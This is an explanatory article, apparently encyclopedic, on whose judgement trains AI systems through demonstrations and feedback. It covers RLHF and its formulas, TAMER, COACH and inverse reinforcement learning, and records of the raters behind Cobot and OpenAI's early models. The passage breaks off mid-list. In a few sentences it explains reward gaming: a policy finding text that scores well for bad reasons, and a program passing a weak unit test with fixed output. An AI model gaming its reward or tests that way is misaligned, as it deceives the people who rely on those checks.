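# Representativeness of Human Teachers in Learning from Demonstration and Feedback

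## How do machines learn from human demonstrations and feedback?

Learning from demonstration and feedback is a family of machine learning methods in which people set the standard for good behaviour. Some people show a machine how to do a task, others score or compare its attempts, and a training procedure adjusts the machine to match what was demonstrated or approved. Engineers use these methods for robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chat assistants. Anyone whose behaviour or judgement serves as a training signal is a teacher. Teachers who show the behaviour are demonstrators, and those who score or compare it are raters. Researchers mostly write "annotator", "labeler" or "crowdworker" instead.

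Each system is taught by a particular group of people, usually far smaller than the group who will use it. This raises the questions of whose judgement the trained system reproduces, how that judgement comes to set the target of training, and whom it can represent beyond the teachers themselves. Answering these questions clearly requires some knowledge of how the training works.

### Policies and teaching signals

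The machine learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and one possible policy is to turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. A language model is also a policy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the prompt (the text that a user types) as the situation and the whole answer as the action.

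Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. The thermostat's reward is easy to write down as one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives a much harder example, a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but nobody wanted. So people have to convey what they want in some other way, and there are three main ones.

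The most direct way for a machine to learn from people is to copy them. In imitation learning, a person performs a task, a system records the performance, and the learner acquires a policy that reproduces it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning. Behavioural cloning uses the recording to fit a policy that predicts the person's action from the situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the objective behind the actions, then trains a policy to pursue it. A famous early example of cloning is ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle that Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1980s. Its neural network took in a 30 by 32 camera image, passed it through five hidden units and chose among 30 outputs to drive the vehicle. ALVINN's developer had already noticed a well-known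 weakness of cloning. Competent drivers stay near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain almost no examples of how to get back from the verge. Some behaviour is also difficult or impossible for people to demonstrate. For example, few people could show a many-jointed robot with a non-human body how to move.

A second method is to let the learner act and have a person score it as it goes. Lambert describes two early systems that did this. In TAMER, people repeatedly scored an agent's actions, and the program fitted a model of those scores, from which it learned how to act. In COACH, the program used praise and criticism to adjust its estimate of how much better an action was than its usual choice. This method takes a lot of human attention. An agent may need thousands of hours of play to become good at an Atari video game, and Christiano and colleagues point out that some of the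 early systems learned only while the trainer was giving feedback.

The third method requires less of the rater, who looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of all these signals, recommends comparisons for the many tasks that people find difficult to demonstrate or score. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game. The contractors chose one clip, called the two equally good, or marked them as impossible to compare, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. Between half an hour and five hours of this work was enough for most of the tasks, and the feedback covered less than 1 percent of the agent's behaviour. About an hour of comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it was unclear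 how to write a reward by hand.

Many more people can teach by giving feedback than by demonstrating, because a rater only has to recognise when a task is done well, whereas a demonstrator has to be able to do it. But a comparison carries less information than a demonstration. Lambert notes that the preferred answer in a pair may only be the better of two wrong ones.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

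Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines imitating human demonstrations with learning from human comparisons of outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that later methods for training language models built on. It starts with a model that has learned to continue text from the web. Given "What is the capital of France?", such a model may continue with more questions about capitals. Training then goes through four steps.

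1. Demonstrators write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. It now answers questions instead of extending them.
2. The model produces several answers to each of a further set of prompts, and raters put them in order. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters between four and nine answers at a time, because one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from these pairs to predict which answer a rater would prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
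4. The first model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the first model towards higher scores.

The fourth step, which Ouyang and colleagues ran on about 31,000 prompts, uses no human labels, so the raters' judgments affect the final policy only through the reward model.

The third step needs a link between scores, which nobody observes, and choices, which are on record. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

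P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their scores, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. If the scores are equal, P is one half. If A leads by 1.1 points, P is about 75 percent, and if A leads by 3 points, it is about 95 percent. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Because P depends only on the gap, adding ten points to every answer's score would change none of the probabilities, so a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

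Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices the raters made. Christiano and colleagues corrected the formula by assuming a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random. People occasionally make mistakes even on easy pairs, and the plain formula gives such mistakes almost no probability when the gap is wide. The standard formula also uses a single r for everyone, which, as Liu and colleagues observe, assumes that all raters have the same preferences.

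The fourth step does not simply chase the highest score. A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, and a policy that strays far from them can find text that scores well for bad reasons. The standard objective therefore sets a penalty against the reward. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π produces, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. The starting policy π₀ is the model after the first step. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the starting ones. It is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x), and it is zero when the two policies agree. The developers choose the number β, which sets how heavily the policy is penalized for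 moving away from π₀. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀ but limits how much it can change to increase reward.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers to the prompt, so the new probabilities add up to one.

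Lowering β makes the new policy favor the higher-scoring answer more strongly. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the starting policy gives each 50 percent. A scores 1.1 points higher, the gap at which a rater would pick A three times in four. With β at 1, the new policy gives A 75 percent, which matches the raters. With β at 0.5 it gives A 90 percent, and with β at 0.1 very nearly 100. The result also depends on the starting policy. If A had started at 1 percent, a β of 0.5 would raise it only to about 8 percent, and an answer that starts at zero stays there whatever its score. The final policy therefore depends on the raters, the demonstrators, the text the model first learned from, and the developers' choice of β.

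In practice, training only approximates this solution, because there are too many possible answers to sum over. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to remove the separate reward model. Their method adjusts the policy directly to fit the raters' choices. It is simpler to run, but it still relies on comparisons from the same people and on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, which need no rater. For tasks that a program cannot check, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names comparisons and rubrics (lists of criteria for marking an answer) as the two dominant forms of supervision. In AI feedback, a model replaces the raters and judges the answers, usually against general written principles or a rubric made for the particular prompt. *A Survey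 on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes how the scores then typically enter the same penalised objective. Much of the raters' influence therefore passes to whoever wrote the principles and whoever trained the judge.

### Where people enter

It is natural to think of the raters as the human part of RLHF, but people shape the result at five points at least.

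The people who write the prompts decide which situations the training covers. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts for InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained, though the labelers wrote the first ones. A different group, usually the researchers, writes the instructions that define a good answer for demonstrators and raters. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors one or two sentences per task, whereas commercial instructions, according to Lambert, are intricate documents full of priorities and corner cases. The wording of the instructions can affect how the finished model behaves. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility" (admitting uncertainty).

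The demonstrators and the raters may or may not be the same people. Raters have rarely written the prompt themselves, so they have to guess from its text alone what the author wanted.

Finally, somebody decides which data to discard. Raters skip prompts that they find unclear, and researchers filter what is left. According to Lambert, companies that buy comparisons from an outside supplier expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Christiano and colleagues left out every pair that a contractor had marked as impossible to compare. There are good reasons for these exclusions, but they are not neutral, because the pairs that people found hardest to judge had no effect on the reward model. Even a complete description of the raters would therefore cover only one of the five groups, and perhaps not the most influential one.

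### Representative and diverse

Whether a sample of teachers is representative depends on the target population, which is the group the sample is meant to represent. For a chat assistant, that might be the paying customers, all users, or everyone affected by its answers. A representative sample matches the target population on the features that affect the teachers' judgements. A diverse pool contains teachers who differ widely from one another, in whatever proportions. People often use "representative" and "diverse" interchangeably, but selecting teachers for one quality can lead to opposite decisions from selecting them for the other.

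Suppose a factory canteen serves 1,000 workers, with 700 on the day shift, 200 on the evening shift and 100 on the night shift. The manager wants to know whether most of them would prefer a hot meal to a cold one, but has time to ask only 30. If 40 percent of the day workers, 60 percent of the evening workers and 90 percent of the night workers would prefer a hot meal, the total is 490, just short of a majority. A representative sample would contain 21 day workers, 6 evening workers and 3 night workers, and on average it would give the correct figure of 49 percent. A diverse pool might contain ten workers from each shift. On average, it would give 19 votes out of 30, or 63 percent, and the manager would wrongly conclude that most workers want a hot meal.

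The diverse pool is still the better sample if the manager is planning a separate menu for each shift, because ten night workers reveal much more than three about what the night shift wants. Even a sample with exactly the right number from every shift can give the wrong answer if preferences depend mainly on whether a worker has a kitchen at home.

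## In what sense does the teacher define the best behaviour?

In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, "optimal" has an exact meaning. A Markov decision process describes the problem by listing the possible situations, the actions open to the learner in each, the probability of every outcome and the reward for every step. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less, and everyone who calculates that total correctly will get the same answer. Chess fits this form well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives its reward as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

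Without the reward, the rest of the description doesn't determine which policy is best. Suppose a delivery robot can drive around a flower bed or straight across it, and crossing saves two minutes. One teacher thinks the damage to the flowers is as bad as a one-minute delay, so crossing is better by one minute. Another thinks it is as bad as a five-minute delay, so driving around is better by three. The teachers agree about the length of both routes and the damage to the flowers, but disagree about how much the damage matters, which no measurement can settle. A robot that learns from the first teacher ought to cross and one that learns from the second ought to drive around, because each robot's only standard for the best behaviour is its teacher's.

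Some learning methods use the teacher's approval in place of the missing reward, and others infer a reward that would explain the teacher's behaviour.

### Approval as the standard

TAMER, one of the early systems that learned from people's scores, is a clear case of using approval directly. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, start from a Markov decision process and delete the reward. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. Knox and Stone write H(s, a) for the signal that this trainer would give to action a in situation s. The program never has H itself, only an estimate of it, Ĥ, which it improves in a loop:

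1. The program takes in the current situation s and predicts Ĥ(s, a) for every available action.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction. This is a greedy choice, because the program never tries a lower-ranked action just to see what would happen.
3. The trainer presses a key or does nothing. If the trainer does nothing, the model stays as it is, since the trainer may have looked away or gone home.
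4. If the trainer pressed a key, the program compares the signal with its prediction and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the difference.

Ĥ gives the same greedy choices as H if it ranks the actions in the same order in every situation, even if its values differ from H's.

A TAMER agent maximises only immediate approval, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the sum of rewards far into the future. In chess, giving up a queen may win the game twenty moves later, and an ordinary learner has to work out which of its moves deserved the credit. Knox and Stone leave that work to the trainer, who is supposed to consider the long-term effects and approve of the sacrifice when it happens. The program still has to allow for the delay in the trainer's responses. In a driving task where the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone spread each signal over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6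 seconds earlier.

Knox and Stone tested the method on Tetris, where an action is the final placement of a falling piece. The program predicted approval from a weighted sum of board features. Nine people each trained an agent three times, and only the third run counted. By the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. Knox and Stone had reached only about 30 lines per game with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, after hundreds of games. Other researchers had cleared far more lines by training on the game's own score. One genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned almost nothing in the first 500. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent any further.

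Knox and Stone conclude that in TAMER "the optimal policy is defined solely by the trainer", who could teach any behaviour that the model can represent. This correctly describes the training objective, since nothing in the loop above refers to cleared lines, and a trainer who preferred tall towers could have taught the agent to build them. However, the researchers choose which features of the board the model uses, and a trainer cannot teach a distinction that those features leave out.

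The experiment did not give the trainers this freedom. Knox and Stone told them to aim for the highest score and then judged the agents by that score. *The Interactive Shaping Problem*, which describes the same research programme, explains that the researchers used only tasks with a predefined performance measure so that they could evaluate the results. The Tetris figures are therefore evidence that people can pass on a goal they have been given. They do not show how much the agents would have differed if the nine trainers had pursued their own goals. Even with a shared goal, the trainers in the driving task differed in skill, and the agents of the best five clearly outperformed those of the worst five.

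An agent can also follow Ĥ faithfully and still disappoint its trainer, because Ĥ may predict the trainer's signals badly or the signals may have poorly expressed what the trainer wanted.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what people do. Unlike a copied action, the reward carries over to new situations. Copying a driver's path around one flower bed gives a program no guidance in a garden where the detour takes ten minutes. If the program has learned how the driver weighs time against damage to flowers, it can work out whether to take the detour. Rawat and Rust point out that economists use the same idea to predict the effects of untried policies, such as a large cut in Denmark's tax on new cars.

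To get from behaviour to reward, the program needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they choose well most of the time, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express it in a formula that became a standard:

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

Here f(path) is a list of the path's features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. The path's total reward, θ · f(path), is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. Z(θ) again makes the probabilities add up to one. For a choice between two paths, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The program fits θ in the same way, by making the observed paths as probable as possible.

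In the delivery robot example, each extra minute has a weight of −1. The first teacher's weight for crossing the flower bed is also −1, so crossing scores −1 and driving round scores −2. The formula predicts that this teacher, steering the robot by hand, will cross on 73 percent of trips. The second teacher's weight is −5, so crossing scores three points lower than driving round, and the predicted rate falls to 5 percent. Inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backwards. If someone crosses on 73 percent of trips, the program infers that this person considers the damage as bad as one extra minute.

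Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected more than 100,000 miles of location data over 12 weeks and divided it into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 percent of these as too short, too circular or too noisy, fitted the weights to a fifth of the rest, and tested them on the remaining 7,403. The model was given only the start and end of each test trip, and its most likely route shared, on average, 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took. For a model that always predicted the fastest route, the figure was 72.4 percent. The weights also assigned a penalty in seconds to each type of turn and road. Google later applied the approach on a larger scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16 to 24 percent improvement in route quality worldwide, from a model that, according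 to Rawat and Rust, has 360 million parameters and was trained on 110 million trips.

These results are good evidence that the method predicts routes, but weaker evidence about what the drivers value. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to all 25 drivers, and those weights reflect what the drivers value only if the drivers choose routes in the way the formula assumes.

### Telling a mistake from a preference

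A person who crosses the flower bed on 73 percent of trips may well think the damage is as bad as losing one minute. But someone who does not care about the flowers, and chooses more carelessly than the formula assumes, would cross just as often. If each minute counts for only half a point, a two-minute saving again gives a gap of one. Someone who values the flowers at five minutes but fails to notice the bed on 82 percent of trips would also cross at the same rate, because they cross 88 percent of the time when unaware of the flowers and 5 percent of the time otherwise, which averages out at 73. A robot working for the first person should cross the bed, while a robot working for the third should go around it.

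More data would help only if the program's designers had given it these three explanations to choose from. If it then also saw trips where the detour took one minute or six, the three people would behave differently enough for it to tell them apart.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and temptation. They modelled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets how impatient the person is. With k at 1 and the delay in days, 100 dollars now beats 110 dollars tomorrow, because the 110 dollars count for only 55. But 110 dollars in 31 days beats 100 dollars in 30 days, because both are discounted by almost the same factor. A person like this makes plans and later abandons them. In one example, a character sets out for a vegetarian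 cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there.

Evans and colleagues gave their program three such trips, two ending at the donut shop and one at the cafe. A program that allowed only for random errors would infer a preference for donuts and treat the cafe visit as an error. The program that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the cafe, which is only slightly better than even, although the figure rises if the program starts by assuming that random errors are less likely. The researchers also showed 120 people two earlier trips to the cafe and then asked them to explain similar journeys. The explanations rated highest were that the character had given in to temptation or avoided it. So people also allow for temptation when they interpret each other's behaviour, although it is harder to establish whether they are right in a particular case.

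Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the problem goes deeper than a shortage of data or of explanations. They describe a person by a pair: a reward function R, which contains everything the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the policy that results, p(R). Suppose a teacher always steers the robot around the flower bed. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

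- The teacher dislikes damage to flowers and chooses well.
- The teacher would love to see the flowers crushed, and always picks whatever is worst by that standard.
- The teacher wants nothing at all and steers round out of a fixed habit.

Watching the teacher in more gardens cannot rule out the last two, because both can be extended to match whatever the teacher does next. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function.

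Preferring the simplest explanation would not lead a program to reject the second and third explanations, even though they are silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and by this measure both do very well. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. The fixed habit is simpler still, because it consists of the behaviour and a reward of zero, and no explanation can be much shorter than the behaviour it generates. A realistic account of a person must include much more, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the silly explanations, assuming that the programming language can express a few basic operations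 briefly. They argue only informally that realistic accounts are much longer, and they label this claim a conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, that no amount of observation can supply. People must already share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about each other's mistakes. But they don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles. If a developer's assumptions decide which of a teacher's actions count as errors, the developer is helping to define the best behaviour.

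It is less clear how much a wrong assumption matters in practice. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also show that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a demonstrator who acts on a slightly mistaken idea of the task, and finds that the learned reward transfers to new settings about as well as the demonstrator does. The last two results are reassuring if the model of the person is already nearly right.

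In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), using the wrong model of a person's irrationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a small nearby reward, unaware of a larger one further off. Under the standard formula, which is based on the assumption that the person knew about both, the walk counts as evidence that the distant reward was not much better.

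One practical remedy is to watch people on tasks where the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that estimated a driver's skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is bad, and proposes using such tasks to learn directly how behaviour relates to reward. This still requires a normative assumption, but one that few people would dispute. The method also relies on people making similar mistakes in tasks where the reward is unknown.

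### The teacher's picture of the learner

Deliberate feedback can also be hard to interpret, even though a teacher who presses a key is at least trying to communicate. Its meaning depends on what the teacher thinks the learner is doing, and designers have often guessed wrongly about this.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The participants watched Sophie move around a kitchen and used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1. They could also click on an object to attach a reward to it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, and the learning program applied every reward to what Sophie had just done.

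Many participants used the rewards to tell her what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf in front of her, which makes sense only as a suggestion to pick it up. Eight of them gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the object she had last used. The program could not represent a reward for a future action, so it treated approval of the next step as approval of the previous one.

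The rewards were also mostly positive, 69.8 percent on average. Most participants already gave mostly positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting nearly everything wrong, so her improvement does not explain the pattern. Several said in interviews that they expected her to learn better from encouragement. All but one of the participants, a small group with more experience of machine learning than average, got the cake baked despite the mismatch. The mismatch can be more serious for a program that adds up rewards over time. If ordinary steps keep earning small rewards, such a program can earn more by wandering about than by finishing the task.

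*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) tested whether feedback on the same action depends on the learner's past behaviour. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. They rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). In the first two episodes, some workers saw the dog walk straight across the green squares, some saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and some saw it take the best route. In the third and last episode, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route.

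The first step of the last episode was identical for everyone. Workers gave it an average of 9.8 if their dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been the same all along, and −10.8 if it had been good. The average for the improving dogs differed statistically significantly from that of each other group. On average, workers therefore rewarded the step in one group and punished it in the other two, although they all had the same instructions about what a good walk was.

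MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH on this finding. It treats feedback as an estimate of a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is what it can expect if it follows that policy from the start. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is positive when the action is better than the learner's current policy. Once that policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, so a teacher who gave feedback this way would gradually stop praising the learner.

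The advantage does not match the dog experiment perfectly. A dog that repeats its usual route does no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, yet dogs that did this received the harshest average rating. People seem to have judged the step partly against the dog's past and partly against the best route. The advantage is still closer to their behaviour than TAMER's assumption that H depends only on the situation and the action. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how that assumption can cause errors when they used TAMER to train a wheeled robot. They taught it to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. The robot then drove forward, because one reward was so far below what TAMER's model had predicted for staying still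 that the updated prediction fell below the one for driving forward.

COACH learned all five behaviours tried on this robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew which kind of feedback suited COACH. In a separate simulation, TAMER did slightly better than COACH when the feedback depended only on the action, and much worse when it reflected improvement, so neither way of interpreting feedback is correct for all teachers.

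Raters who compare finished pieces of behaviour also make assumptions about the learner. Suppose a rater compares two clips of a robot carrying a tray of glasses, one where it heads for the stairs and one where it heads for a ramp. The stairs are a minute quicker, but a fall would mean twenty minutes of sweeping up. A rater who thinks the robot falls on the stairs once in a hundred trips expects an average of 0.2 minutes of sweeping and prefers the stairs, while one who thinks it falls once in ten expects two minutes and prefers the ramp. Both raters want the same thing, but a reward model fitted to their choices would represent them as having opposite preferences.

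In a study with human participants, Dandekar (2025, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*) found that beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affect the preferences people report, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. The paper also derives a limit on how much worse the final policy can get as raters' beliefs move away from an ideal set. In Dandekar's simulations, having raters assume a perfectly competent agent was often not the best choice, and in the example this assumption would send a clumsy robot down the stairs.

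This matters when choosing teachers to represent a population. Two raters who disagree about the stairs may only need a better briefing, but the two teachers who disagree about the flower bed would still disagree if they knew everything about the robot. A researcher cannot tell from the answers alone which kind of disagreement it is.

### Checks that replace judgement

For some tasks, a program can check the result without a human judge. A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. A proof checker verifies that every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language follows from the rules. If passing the check is the reward, "optimal" again has an exact meaning, and the trainer's patience and skill no longer limit the learner. That is why Tetris programs trained on the game's score could clear far more than the 66 lines TAMER reached with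 human training. In *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, Knox and Stone later described an improved version of TAMER that did perhaps five to ten times better than the first, which was still only several hundred lines. In chess, as Rawat and Rust note, programs that train by playing against themselves have surpassed the best human players.

People still choose the task and how to check performance on it. The designers of Tetris decided that cleared lines earn points, and Knox and Stone chose to measure performance by counting them. A programmer decides which inputs a unit test will try. If the only test of a sorting program is whether it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, a program that prints 1, 2, 3 whatever the input will pass. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but a mathematician has to decide whether that statement expresses the theorem people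 care about and whether it was worth proving. A clock and a soil sensor on the delivery robot's wheels would measure time and detect damage more reliably than any teacher, but someone would still have to decide how much extra delivery time is acceptable to spare a flower bed.

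## Who are the people whose judgement trains today's models?

If a learner's only standard is its teacher's, it matters who the teacher is. Four projects between 2000 and 2022 kept fairly detailed records of who their teachers were. One used volunteers to train an agent in a chat room. The others used paid contractors, one to train a program to summarise forum posts and two to train language-model assistants. The people who rate the newest models may differ from all of these teachers in number, training and country, but the older records still show how a developer arrives at a particular group of teachers and how a few of them can end up doing most of the teaching.

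### Volunteers in a chat room

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world where people talk in shared rooms and act by typing verbs such as "hug". A program called Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a busy public room. In 2000 its developers let it act unprompted and learn from people's reactions. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions: staying silent, raising a topic in one of four ways, remarking on the mood of the room, introducing two users to each other, or starting one of two kinds of "roll call". In a roll call, a local word game, one user announces a feeling, such as being tired of a news story, and everyone who shares it joins in. Any user could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. Hugs and spanks also counted as reward and punishment, but carried less weight.

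The Cobot experiment ran from 10 May to 10 October 2000, according to *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues). Cobot took 63,123 actions, and 254 users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, or 5 percent. An equal split would have been about 12 actions per user, but *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that 218 users gave feedback 20 times or fewer and 15 gave it 50 times or more. One person, called User M, responded to 594 actions, 19 percent of all those that received feedback.

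The developers expected a few people to do much of the training and did not want them to control Cobot's behaviour, so the program learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. For most users, the learned policy stayed close to an equal chance for every action. Isbell and colleagues suggest that these users gave too little feedback for the program to detect a strong preference, and may not have had one. User M's policy gave roll calls a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.22 if all nine actions were equally likely. User S, who gave feedback 69 times, liked remarks about the mood of the room, and S's policy gave them a probability of 0.38 instead of 0.11.

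Unlike M, User O seemed to dislike roll calls when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. A single policy fitted to everybody's feedback would have had to combine these conflicting preferences, and M gave far more feedback than most other people. Mixing a separate policy for each person limits M's influence. If M is in the room with nine people for whom the program has learned no preference, and each of the ten policies counts equally, roll calls come up about 30 percent of the time, which is somewhat more often than by chance but far less often than M would like.

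Separate policies could stop M from dominating, but Cobot could not learn from them what quieter users wanted. The amount of feedback was a poor guide to how satisfied people were. M and S both gave less feedback as Cobot learned their preferences, apparently because they saw no need to keep rewarding it when it already did what they wanted. Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, even though its behaviour had moved closer to what its most active teachers wanted.

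### OpenAI's summarisation raters

A developer who pays for feedback can decide who gives it and how much each person gives. OpenAI did this when it trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, define the goal as summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", meaning the researchers' own. The researchers could not make enough comparisons themselves, so they hired raters to stand in for them, not to represent Reddit's users.

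In an earlier project, raters had given high marks to summaries that the project's researchers considered fairly poor. To avoid this, Stiennon and colleagues began by comparing many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few early raters, and wrote instructions. They then recruited raters through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New raters went through paid training in which, for some pairs, they learned at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. During the project, the researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, sometimes discussed disagreements by video call, and dismissed the workers who performed worst.

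On the comparisons that the researchers had checked most, raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. The margins of error overlap, so the raters may not have matched the researchers any better than the researchers matched each other, but they had become about as good a substitute for a researcher as another researcher would have been. After researchers discussed the comparisons with one another, their agreement rose to about 95 percent, which suggests that discussion could resolve much of the original disagreement.

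One of the harder comparisons concerned a post by someone who was about to shop for a wedding dress. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she was afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary stated that she had doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridesmaids' ability to get things done. The other stated that she thought she would cry and offend her mother-in-law. Stiennon and colleagues considered the first summary inaccurate, because she had not said she doubted whether to try on dresses. They considered the second accurate but too narrow. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second.

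The researchers picked this example because it divided people. They would probably have missed this division in ordinary data collection, because they usually paid for only one judgement per pair. The reward model would have learned to prefer whichever summary that one rater chose. Taking the majority choice of three raters on the same pair raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but Stiennon and colleagues still preferred to spend the money on judgements of new pairs.

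The researchers also tried leaving out the raters who agreed least with other raters or with the researchers themselves, but this did not improve the reward model, so low agreement did not mean that a rater's work was useless. The result is stronger than it may seem, because the researchers chose between reward models using only judgements that they expected to match their own about 80 percent of the time.

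### The forty contractors behind InstructGPT

Two years later, OpenAI needed raters for a much wider range of prompts, some of them on sensitive subjects. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write demonstrations and compare answers for InstructGPT. They wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they tested candidates in four ways:

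- Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the marks with their own.
- Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
- Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

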